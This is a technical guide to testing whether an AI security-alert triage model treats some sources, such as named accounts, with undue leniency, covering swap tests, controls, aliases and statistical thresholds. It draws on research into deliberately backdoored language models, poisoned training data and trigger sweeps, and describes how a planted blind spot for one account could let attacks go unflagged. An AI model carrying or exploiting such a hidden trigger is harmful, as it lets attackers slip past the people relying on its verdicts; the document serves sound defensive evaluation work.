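A test should change only one source at a time. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that could shift power between countries, swaps the user's country and the target's country together in its main comparisons, so those comparisons can't show which country the model reacts to. When *PowerBench* estimated the two effects separately, they were about equal in one set of control requests and cancelled out. A tester who swaps an alert's user and host together could likewise see no change even though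 the model reacts to both.

Each version of an alert should also be tested in a fresh session. Kondapally and colleagues asked models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and found a larger bias against African-American English when they showed the model both tweets of a pair side by side. A triage model given both versions of an alert is doing a different task from its daily one. If the live system sends alerts in batches, the test should too, with the two versions in separate batches.

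With *n* malicious cases, the effect of a source on the miss rate is:

swap gap = (cases missed only under this source − cases missed only under the other) / *n*

Cases that the model misses under both names, or catches under both, cancel out. The results should include both counts in the numerator as well as the gap, because the gap can be small even when many verdicts change with the name.

Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, the closest published example of a swap test in a security task, shows why. They gave eight released models the same code with different descriptions of its author. One pair of descriptions contrasted the team's principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero, with a newly hired graduate. The other contrasted a long-time contributor known for efficient code with a first-time contributor whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. The table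 gives the results for five of the models on C and C++ code. A positive number means the model found more of the flaws when the author had the lower standing.

| Model | Security engineer or new graduate | Long-time or first-time contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 points | +45.9 points |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

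The description of the author changed Claude's verdict on 27 flaws. Claude missed 12 only when the author was described as the security engineer and 15 others only when the author was described as the graduate. The gap is just 0.7 points because it reflects only the difference between those two counts, which is three flaws.

Testing harmless code also showed that a higher detection rate didn't mean a model was better at finding flaws. Llama 3.3's detection rate was 45.9 points higher for the first-time contributor's code, but its false alarm rate also rose by 44.6 points because it had simply become more likely to call code vulnerable. Models in the experiment often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw.

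These models had no planted bias, and nobody had fine-tuned them for the test. A fine-tuned model may well inherit such a reaction to job titles from its base model. That is worth knowing before deployment, but it is a reaction to status in general. To test for bias towards one engineer, the tester should compare that engineer with others who have the same title.

### When the source should matter

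In code review, the right answer depends only on the code. Senior engineers may write fewer flaws on average, but that doesn't change whether a particular piece of code is flawed. Alerts are different because they contain incomplete evidence, and the source is part of that evidence. Reading 40,000 files at two in the morning is normal for a backup account, but a receptionist's account that does the same has probably been stolen, so a model is right to give the two alerts different verdicts.

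A swap test therefore needs pairs in which the right answer stays the same. There are several ways to write them:

- Use evidence that is damning for any account. No backup job involves copying stored passwords and sending them to an unknown outside address.
- Swap within a role, for instance one backup account for another with the same permissions and schedule.
- State the relevant facts in the alert and keep them fixed. If both versions say that the account has no job scheduled at that hour and has never opened the folder before, the name adds little.

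Even damning evidence can have an innocent explanation. A company's own red team may run Mimikatz during an exercise, for example, so the tester should state in the alert that no exercise is under way. Before the tester runs the pairs, two analysts should independently label both versions of each one, and the tester should drop any pair on which the analysts disagree. If an analyst would close the alert for one name but not the other, either the tester overlooked a legitimate reason for the difference or the team itself is biased.

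The suite should also include pairs in which the answer should change, such as the backup account and the receptionist. A model that ignored sources would pass every swap test but still report the nightly backup as data theft.

### Controls

A verdict may change when Alice's name replaces Bob's simply because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, measured how much answers changed when a line in the prompt stated the user's nationality. Comparisons with a neutral description of the user gave changes of a similar size, and *Poli-Bias* suggests that part of the effect may come from adding any such line. The comparison for "user: Alice" should therefore be "user:" followed by another name, because removing the field changes more than the source.

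A version with a neutral entry is still useful as a third comparison, because it shows which name changes the verdict. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, most of Mistral's 23.5-point gap came from undue leniency towards the security engineer. Compared with a prompt that mentioned no author, detection fell by 17.5 points for the engineer's code and rose by 6 points for the graduate's.

**Invented names** show how the model treats a source it can't have seen in training, but they aren't automatically neutral. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute, then repeated the test with made-up countries. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that favoured China among the real countries, rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. The French model Mistral rated Bretherland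 highest. A tester should use several invented names that resemble the real ones in language, length and format, so that an invented service account, for example, looks like the company's other service accounts.

Testing **similar names** shows how far a bias spreads. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of deliberately backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one model to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also had this effect in up to 97% of cases, although neither was planted as a trigger. A bias planted for one administrator could similarly extend to others. If the tester then used those others as the comparison group, the swap gap would be close to zero.

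**Putting the name in an irrelevant field** helps test whether the model reacts to the source itself or only to its name. For example, the alert concerns Bob, but Alice appears as the person who last edited the alert template. If the model closes the alert, an attacker may be able to exploit the bias without using Alice's account, by getting her name into a file name or comment.

**Harmless cases from the same source** show whether the model can still distinguish them from harmful ones. They also reveal the opposite bias, in which the model flags everything a particular user does.

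Bladon and Bent used another control that suits general models, asking each question once about which country acted more justifiably and once about which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should reverse its answer, so an unchanged answer suggests a habit such as picking the first option. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed this check consistently enough for the main analysis. A triage model that can follow new instructions could receive the same alert twice, once with "1" meaning benign and once with "1" meaning malicious. A model fine-tuned to give fixed codes may not cope with the reversal, so testers have to use the harmless cases to check for habitual answers instead.

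### Aliases and formats

One person can appear in the logs as "Alice Berg", "aberg", "CORP\aberg", an e-mail address and a long account number. To a language model these are different strings, and a bias may apply to some of them but not others.

Hughes and colleagues' experiments show that a model can apply a bias to names that were missing from the poisoned examples. The examples for the Biden trigger used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never "Joe Biden", which the researchers kept for testing. They trained another set of models to express hostility towards Elon Musk and listed aliases for him, including "the Tesla CEO" and "the SpaceX founder". Such generalisation relies on what the model has already learned about famous people. A model won't have learned such facts about Alice Berg, so it will connect her e-mail address with her account number only if its training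 data or the alert links them.

The most important format to test is the one the live system uses to pass the source to the model. A test with display names is weak evidence about a model that sees only account numbers. Testing every source in every format multiplies the work, so a team can first run the full list in the live format, then add the other formats for its most sensitive accounts and any source with an odd result. Differences in upper and lower case are also worth testing, since log systems often handle case differently.

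### One alert in eight variants

The following suite uses the kind of alert that Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote for their experiment. The malicious version reports that Mimikatz.exe ran on a laptop and copied stored passwords, and that no security exercise is under way. The harmless version reports that the company's own update program ran on schedule. Alice and Bob do the same job, and Odrin Valk doesn't exist.

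| Variant | Sound model | Model biased towards Alice | Always "benign" | Always "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz, user Alice | Malicious | **Benign** | Benign | Malicious |
| Mimikatz, user Bob | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Malicious |
| Mimikatz, user Odrin Valk | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Malicious |
| Mimikatz, user Alicia | Malicious | Malicious, unless the bias spreads | Benign | Malicious |
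| Mimikatz, user alice@example.com | Malicious | Benign, if the bias covers the address | Benign | Malicious |
| Mimikatz, user Bob, template edited by Alice | Malicious | Benign, if the name works anywhere | Benign | Malicious |
| Update program, user Alice | Benign | Benign | Benign | Malicious |
| Update program, user Bob | Benign | Benign | Benign | Malicious |

Bob's Mimikatz alert distinguishes the biased model from the one that closes every alert, and the two update alerts distinguish the sound model from the one that flags every alert.

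If the model closes the alerts for Alice and Bob but flags the one for Odrin Valk, it may be lenient towards everyone whose name was in the training data, or it may have flagged the invented name because it is unusual. Testing more invented names, and the names of some real employees who joined after the training data was collected, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model closes only the alert in which Alice edited the template, the extra line about the edit may be the cause, and the tester should repeat the test with Bob as the editor.

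One wrong answer on one alert can be an accident, so the tester needs the same eight variants for many different attacks before concluding much from a pattern. The team needs more attacks to detect a smaller bias.

### A sweep through planted backdoors

Researchers can check whether such tests work by running them on models with a known bias. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for this purpose, starting from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For every configuration, they also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

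Two of their four planted behaviours resemble targeted bias in security work. In the first, the model classifies messages as "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger "pls" makes it call harmful messages safe. The second is the hostility towards Elon Musk, which is triggered by any mention of him in the prompt.

| Planted behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message called safe | 70–100% in five models, 15% in Llama 3.1 8B | 0–14% |
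| Hostile answer about Musk | 55–100% | 0–3% |

The figures are for the strongest backdoor of each type in each model. For most of the models, 10% of the data was poisoned, which is a high share.

To look for the triggers, the researchers made a list of about 24,000 random pieces of text from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

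The paper's abstract describes the sweep as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is a generous reading of 14 out of 28. Some backdoors had barely any effect, so no behavioural test could have found them. In other cases, the trigger worked but so did almost any other candidate. One version of the safety classifier, based on Qwen3 4B, changed its answer for 97% of the random candidates, so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. Another model dropped its refusals so easily that the trigger ranked 345th. A tester who compared "Alice" only with an empty field would seriously misjudge such a model, because nearly any added word would look like a trigger.

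Gradient-based search did worse. It uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a string would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, so it needs no list of candidates. It found some of the many strings that can make the model misbehave for other reasons, but never a planted trigger.

The sweep succeeded only because the planted trigger was on the candidate list and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. An inventory sweep has the same requirements. A security team can often meet them when testing for bias about a source, since it knows the names of its own accounts and the field in which they appear. An inventory is also shorter than 24,000 random strings. Testing 2,000 sources with 150 alerts each takes 300,000 runs, but a team can reduce that by starting with a few alerts per source and adding more where the results look odd. Finding a trigger that is not in the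 inventory, such as a date or a combination of two fields, requires other methods.

### Biases found in released models

The best-known search of this kind in a released model tested code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reports asking the model to write code and changing only a phrase about whom the code was for. Each phrase combined a type of organisation, such as a financial institution, with a political reference, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike paired each of 50 tasks with each of 121 phrases and sent every prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers.

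DeepSeek's model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given these names negative associations as a side effect.

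The two figures that CrowdStrike highlights come from cases that differ in two ways, the control system and the mention of Tibet, and either may account for part of the increase. The proper comparison is with a control system that has no stated location, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for that. Its list includes a better pair, a cybersecurity company that tracks "Chinese hackers" and one that tracks "malicious hackers", but it doesn't give those results either.

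The grading adds some uncertainty because the language model that judged the code agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sample answers. Grading errors do little harm if they are equally common for all versions, but the word "Tibet" in a comment or page title may itself affect the judge's grades. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should remove the source's name from the answers before grading.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several attempts to repeat CrowdStrike's result, none of which showed a noticeable effect. The most direct one tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs per task. That makes 100 answers per version, too few to detect an 8-point increase reliably. The judge also rated 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. gersonkroiz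 warns that the approach may be at fault, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the team had no security background. The failure is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, but the finding still lacks independent confirmation on the same model.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) used the same prompt template on five newer models, four Chinese and one American. When the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 5% and 20% for two other Chinese models. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The controls, which were better than CrowdStrike's, included harmless clients, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club, and pairs of politically sensitive requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia.

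The results have weaknesses, though. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs because the models refused so many requests. If a model refuses more often for some clients than for others, the remaining code can't be compared fairly. Some personas also differed in more than nationality. The American engineer's description mentioned strict security standards and a rigorous review, while the neutral engineer's gave no security guidance. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It also sells AI security services and recommends a ban on Chinese models in US government work, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

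*SecDrift* (2026) compared the code that models wrote for different business sectors and found differences of up to 4 percentage points, which were within sampling noise and did not recur. Differences between models were more consistent. This doesn't contradict CrowdStrike, since a model could react to Tibet without reacting to a client's industry, but it shows that not every change of context affects the code.

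DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for only 43% of the prompts in *SecDrift*, and 1.8% of that code was vulnerable. The same model had rates of 19% and 85% in two other studies, because the tasks and graders differed. A tester therefore can't use a published rate as the baseline for a suspicious source. Both versions of each case have to go through the same suite and the same grader.

A model may also refuse to classify one source's alerts, returning an apology or an empty line instead. If the surrounding software closes any alert not labeled "malicious", a refusal is as dangerous as a wrong verdict. The results for each source should therefore have a separate column for answers that are neither "benign" nor "malicious".

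## How many tests are enough, and when a difference counts

Chance can lead an unbiased model to miss an attack, or a biased model to catch several in a row that it is biased to miss. The number of tests a team needs depends on the size of the bias, the model's usual miss rate and the number of sources. For example, a company might have 2,000 sources and a triage model that normally misses 10% of staged attacks. The tester wants to know whether the model's miss rate is far higher than 10% for any one source.

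Few published evaluations include the necessary calculations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey that found only 16% of over 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the tester runs 100 different attacks under Alice's name and the model catches them all. Its true miss rate for Alice may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Attacks are independent if missing one doesn't make the model more likely to miss another.

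For 100 attacks, the chance of a clean run drops to 5% when the miss rate is 2.95%. A model with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. The rule of three gives the limit for other numbers of tests:

highest plausible miss rate after zero misses ≈ 3 / *n*

| Attacks tested, none missed | The miss rate could still be |
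|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. It also notes that a drug can still have a side effect that never appeared in its trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

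To show with 95% confidence that a source's miss rate is below 2%, the limit that Ndichu and colleagues call typical, a tester needs about 150 attacks without a miss. That number is 3 divided by the limit. After one miss, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the tester needs about 235 attacks in total. After two, it becomes 6.3 and the total is about 315.

The usual error bar, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that it shrinks to zero width when a model makes no mistakes, as if the result were certain. For small test sets they recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. Arawjo's simulations also support using Wilson for a single rate. For a host with 10 misses in 50 attacks, the measured miss rate is 20% and the Wilson interval runs from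 11% to 33%.

All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Here, the model missed none of the fixed set of 100 attacks on Alice, and the 3% limit is an estimate for other attacks of the same kinds. If the tester staged only password thefts, the limit doesn't cover ransomware.

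### Counting the pairs that differ

In a swap test, only the pairs with different answers carry information about the name. If the name has no effect, each such pair is equally likely to go against Alice or Bob.

Suppose six pairs differ, and in all six the model misses the attack only under Alice's name. The chance of six fair coin tosses all landing on Alice's side is 1 in 64. Six on Bob's side would be just as lopsided, so the chance doubles to 2 in 64, or 0.031. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the name made no difference. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. If only five pairs differ, all in the same direction, the p-value is 0.0625, just above that threshold.

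This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which is less strict with small samples, so five pairs would be enough.

When the pairs differ in both directions, the test result depends on how uneven the split is. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, Claude's 27 changed verdicts split 12 to 15, which gives a p-value of 0.70, so the changes are no evidence that Claude favoured either author.

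The number of attacks needed to produce enough differing pairs depends on the size of the bias. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning this. For an 80% chance of finding a gap *d* at the 0.05 level, it reduces to:

*n* ≈ 7.8 × *v* / *d*²

Here *v* is the variance of the difference within a pair. If the model misses 40% of attacks under Alice's name and 10% under Bob's, and the two sets of misses are unrelated, *v* is 0.33 and the tester needs about 30 attacks to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680. But the same attacks are usually hard for a model whatever the name. If it misses every attack under Alice's name that it misses under Bob's, plus a few more, about 150 attacks are enough to detect the rise from 10% to 15%.

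A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore reports how large a change each comparison could have missed. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in their behaviour on other topics. With 30 questions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but for a model that gave it 63% of the time, the change had to be 8 to 11 points. Likewise, in triage, a bias is easiest to detect on attacks that the model otherwise catches reliably.

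### Correcting for 2,000 sources

If the tester checks 2,000 unbiased sources and treats any p-value below 0.05 as proof of bias, up to 100 will look biased by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025. This keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one source below 5%. If 16 pairs differ, all in the same direction, the p-value is 0.000031, which is just too high. With 17 such pairs it is 0.000015, which is low enough.

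Testing 2,000 sources instead of one raises the requirement only from six pairs to 17. For the source with a 40% miss rate, the number of attacks needed rises from about 30 to about 100. Most of the extra work comes from running those 100 attacks for every source, and running each one again under a comparison name.

Clean results need the same correction. To state with 95% confidence that all 2,000 sources have miss rates below some limit, the tester has to replace the 3 in the rule of three with 10.6. A hundred clean tests per source then rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

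Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict alternative. It limits the average share of flagged sources that are flagged wrongly, for example to 5%. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the sources by p-value, lowest first. It compares the first p-value with 0.05 × 1/2,000, the second with 0.05 × 2/2,000, and so on. It then flags every source up to the last one that meets its threshold.

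| Rule | Threshold | Differing pairs needed, all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| One source, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 6 |
| Bonferroni, 2,000 sources | 0.000025 | 17 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, one biased source | 0.000025 | 17 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, ten equally clear cases | 0.00025 | 13 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 100 equally clear cases | 0.0025 | 10 |

The gain from using Benjamini–Hochberg depends on how many sources the model is biased about. If an attacker plants a blind spot for one account, there is only one source to find, and the two methods require the same evidence. Skewed training data may bias the model about dozens of service accounts at once, and Benjamini–Hochberg then finds more of them than the other method does.

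Fairness researchers face the same problem with groups of people. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) treats an audit as many simultaneous tests, which can flag some groups and certify others as adequately served. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which groups to flag. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no group is treated unfairly, every flag is false. A team that flags one source among 2,000 therefore can't assume it is 95% likely to be a real case.

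Cherian and Candès's method relies on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results. Arawjo and Bowyer et al. both found that ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small test sets, so the method suits a few large log systems better than 2,000 accounts with ten alerts each.

### Screening first, then testing

Testing every source with a hundred attacks would take 200,000 model calls, most of them on sources with no bias. Geneticists have a similar problem when they test thousands of genes on a limited budget. *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs* (Zehetmayer and Posch, 2012) studies designs that measure every gene a few times and then examine only the promising ones with larger samples.

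In the running example, the tester first runs ten attacks for each source, which takes 20,000 calls, and flags any source with four or more misses. At the normal miss rate of 10%, the chance of at least four misses in ten is 1.28%, so about 26 unbiased sources are flagged by chance. If the true miss rate for a source is 40%, the source has a 62% chance of being flagged, and if the model always misses its attacks, it is certain to be flagged.

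The tester then runs 200 new attacks for each flagged source. For the 26 sources flagged by chance, this takes about 5,200 calls, which brings the total to about 25,000. Running 200 attacks for every source would take 400,000 calls.

The second stage separates the two kinds of source almost perfectly. In 200 tests, an unbiased source should have about 20 misses, and a source with a 40% miss rate should have about 80. If the tester flags any source with 40 or more misses, an unbiased source has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of being flagged. The tester then runs the same attacks under comparison names to check whether the name is causing the extra misses.

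The first stage is the weak point, because it overlooks 38% of the sources with a 40% miss rate. More attacks per source improve it:

| Attacks per source | Flag at | Calls | Unbiased sources flagged | Caught at a 25% miss rate | Caught at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 misses | 20,000 | 26 | 22% | 62% |
| 20 | 6 | 40,000 | 23 | 38% | 87% |
| 30 | 8 | 60,000 | 16 | 49% | 96% |
| 50 | 11 | 100,000 | 19 | 74% | 99.8% |

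The tester could instead keep the ten attacks and flag any source with three or more misses. That would catch 83% of the sources with a 40% miss rate, but it would also flag about 140 unbiased sources and add 28,000 calls in the second stage. Doubling the first stage to 20 attacks takes slightly fewer calls in total and catches more of the biased sources.

The right threshold depends on how often the model normally misses attacks. The best standard method in Tsegai and colleagues' test missed 40% of them. If a model misses that many whatever the source, a threshold of four misses in ten would flag over 1,200 unbiased sources. If the tester chooses attacks that the model normally misses only 2% of the time, two misses in ten are enough for a flag. The screen then catches 95% of the sources with a 40% miss rate and flags about 32 unbiased ones.

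Ten attacks are enough for a screen but not for an estimate of the miss rate. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Four misses in ten also overstate the typical flagged source's miss rate, because the screen picks out sources whose misses were raised by chance. Kaplan saw this effect after choosing the two kinds of behaviour that had changed most in a first run for closer study. One had dropped about 18 points in that run but only 12 on newly written questions.

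The simplest remedy is to judge each flagged source by its second-stage results alone. Zehetmayer and Posch show that a tester can also combine both stages, but the calculation then has to account for the first-stage selection, which simply adding the misses together doesn't do.

### When 200 alerts are not 200 tests

All these figures assume independent attacks. Suppose a tester writes ten attack reports and turns each into 20 alerts by changing the times and file names. If the model reacts only to the underlying report, the 200 alerts amount to ten tests. Zero misses would then be consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%, rather than the 1.5% that the rule of three gives for 200 tests.

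In practice, alerts from the same template are usually similar but not interchangeable. If each template has *m* alerts and the correlation between their results is *r*, the effective number of tests is:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose 200 alerts are built from 10 templates, with 20 alerts per template, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 alerts then give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Miller found the same kind of effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

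Miller's correction needs many groups to work. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, it still gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data, while a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each group did well. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which also estimate how much results vary between groups. It warns that a single figure for this variation is only approximate when some groups are far more repetitive than others. A simpler option is to count each template once. Kaplan tested six versions of each of 30 questions but based the statistics on 30 units, not 180.

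Using the same ten attacks for every source creates another problem. Suppose the model ignores names and always misses the same 10% of attacks, so every source gets the same score. Usually the ten attacks include fewer than four that the model misses, and the screen flags no sources. But in about one test in 78, the ten include four or more, and the screen flags all 2,000 sources. The average is still 26 false flags per test, although each test produces either none or 2,000.

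The tester can draw ten attacks at random from a larger pool for each source, which brings the number of false flags back to around 26. Or the tester can keep the same ten attacks for every source and compare the results, as in a swap test. This makes the comparisons more precise, but ten attacks cover few situations, so the test will miss a bias that affects only other kinds of attack.

### Random answers and wrong labels

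Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same alert can get different verdicts on different runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The tester should therefore run some alerts twice under the same name to see how many verdicts change by chance. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the two models. The difference between identical runs looked statistically significant in two of them, the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

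Repeating each alert and averaging the answers reduces this noise, but 20 runs of one alert don't count as 20 separate tests. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halved the variance. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeats help most in paired tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on 164 programming tasks. Comparing the models' separate scores could detect only differences of 11 points or more, while pairing the results and averaging repeats lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

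Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a good substitute. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. It also doesn't always make the answers repeatable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy still had a standard deviation of up to nine points at temperature zero.

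Tests have to use the same settings as the live system, including whether the model reasons before answering. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models behaved normally with reasoning switched on, but gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often with it switched off.

Wrong labels limit how low the measured miss rate can go. If 2% of the alerts labeled "malicious" are really harmless, a perfect model will seem to miss 2% of attacks. Wrong labels affect a swap test less, because the same wrong label applies under both names and its effect largely cancels out.

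Code review has an additional source of error when another model grades the answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust a limit for a grader's mistakes. Suppose the limit is a 2% miss rate, and the grader recognises 90% of real misses but reports 5% of correct answers as misses. A model exactly at the limit would show an apparent miss rate of 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.02, or 6.7%.

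The tester also has to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If people have checked only 100 of the answers, and 20 of those were misses, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the pass mark to 2.7%, even with 10,000 machine-graded answers. A perfect model would usually fail, because the grader would wrongly mark about 5% of its answers as misses. For a perfect model to pass even half the time, people would need to have checked about 460 correct answers. A 2% limit is therefore hard to verify with an imperfect grader.

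More test cases don't remove the error that comes from the grader. Messing had three models grade the safety of 141 answers, and the choice of grader was the largest source of uncertainty in the average. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than they should have been. Arawjo warns that close agreement between a grader and humans doesn't justify treating its grades as correct, since small errors that favour one side can still create a false difference.

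### Tuning on the test

A test suite loses its value when developers use it to improve the model. If the model misses six attacks on Alice and the developers add those attacks to the training data, a second run with no misses shows mainly that the model has learned those six.

Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even without retraining on the test cases. A model with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of catching 60 attacks in a row. If a team makes 20 versions with the same 5% miss rate and tests each on 60 new attacks, there is a 61% chance that at least one catches all 60. The team should therefore test the chosen version again on a separate set of attacks that played no part in its selection, and replace that set once its results have influenced a change to the model.

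### Using the probability of "benign"

A verdict doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer. Suppose the model calls an attack malicious under both names, but the probability of "benign" was 30% for Alice and 2% for Bob. The swap test finds no difference, although the odds of "benign" were 21 times as high for Alice.

Where a service or downloaded model provides these probabilities, the tester can calculate a score for each version of an alert:

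score = ln(probability of "benign") − ln(probability of "malicious")

The difference between the two scores in a pair measures the effect of the name on that alert. One-word or one-digit verdicts, like the "1" and "2" in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment, are ideal because the model generates them in one step. Miller recommends using the probabilities of the answers in such cases, since this removes the noise from choosing answers at random.

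For numerical differences between pairs, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both their direction and relative size. With ten attacks, the test's lowest possible p-value is 0.002, far above the Bonferroni threshold for 2,000 sources. The average score is still useful in the first stage, because it can put a source near the top of the list before the model has missed any attacks.

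A shift can be consistent but too small to matter. If the probability of "benign" rises from 0.01% to 0.02% on every alert, the result will be highly statistically significant, but the model will still catch practically every attack. The tester should decide in advance how large a rise in the miss rate would matter, then check whether a suspicious shift changes the model's actual verdicts, especially on subtle attacks.

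The method is less useful for models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. That reasoning has often already determined the verdict, so the verdict's probability mostly reflects one chain of reasoning. The tester then has to average over several runs.

Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. The stated figure is itself generated text, so it varies from run to run, and models often give round numbers such as 0.9 that hide small shifts. It also comes from the same weights as the bias, which is why Kaplan rejects a model's description of itself as evidence of drift. A model trained to dismiss Alice's alerts may well report high confidence in dismissing them. The tester should still record the figure in a system like Canale's, where it helps determine whether an analyst sees the alert.

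## Comparing the model with its base and with a clean fine-tune

A swap test can show that the suspect model, the fine-tuned model under test, misses more attacks under the backup account's name than under other names, but it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the difference. The base model may already have had the same bias. To find out, the tester runs the same cases on a second model, called the reference, and compares its results with the suspect model's.

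### Choosing the reference

| Reference | What the comparison shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What changed during fine-tuning | It may be too bad at the task for its miss rates to mean anything |
| Clean fine-tune | Which of those changes any fine-tune on this task would bring | Someone has to train it, and its data may have the same fault |
| Model now in use | What the team would gain or lose by switching | It may already have the same bias |

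The base model is the easiest reference to obtain, but it often can't do the task. The base models in the Alice experiment, for instance, probably called every alert malicious, so the fact that they missed no malicious alerts was not evidence that they were fair. Before using a base model as a reference, the tester should check that it also recognises harmless alerts.

If the base model doesn't give useful answers, adding a few solved examples to the prompt may help, but the suspect model must then get the same examples. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that models without chat training usually need such examples, or further training, before they give useful answers. The tester can also compare the probability of "benign" across names, which may differ even if the base model always answers "malicious".

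The reference also has to be the same size and version as the model being tested. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of gender bias in models for job recommendations, compared two fine-tuned versions of a large model with the smaller model of the same family because it had no results for the large model before fine-tuning. It warns that the differences it found mix the effects of fine-tuning and size.

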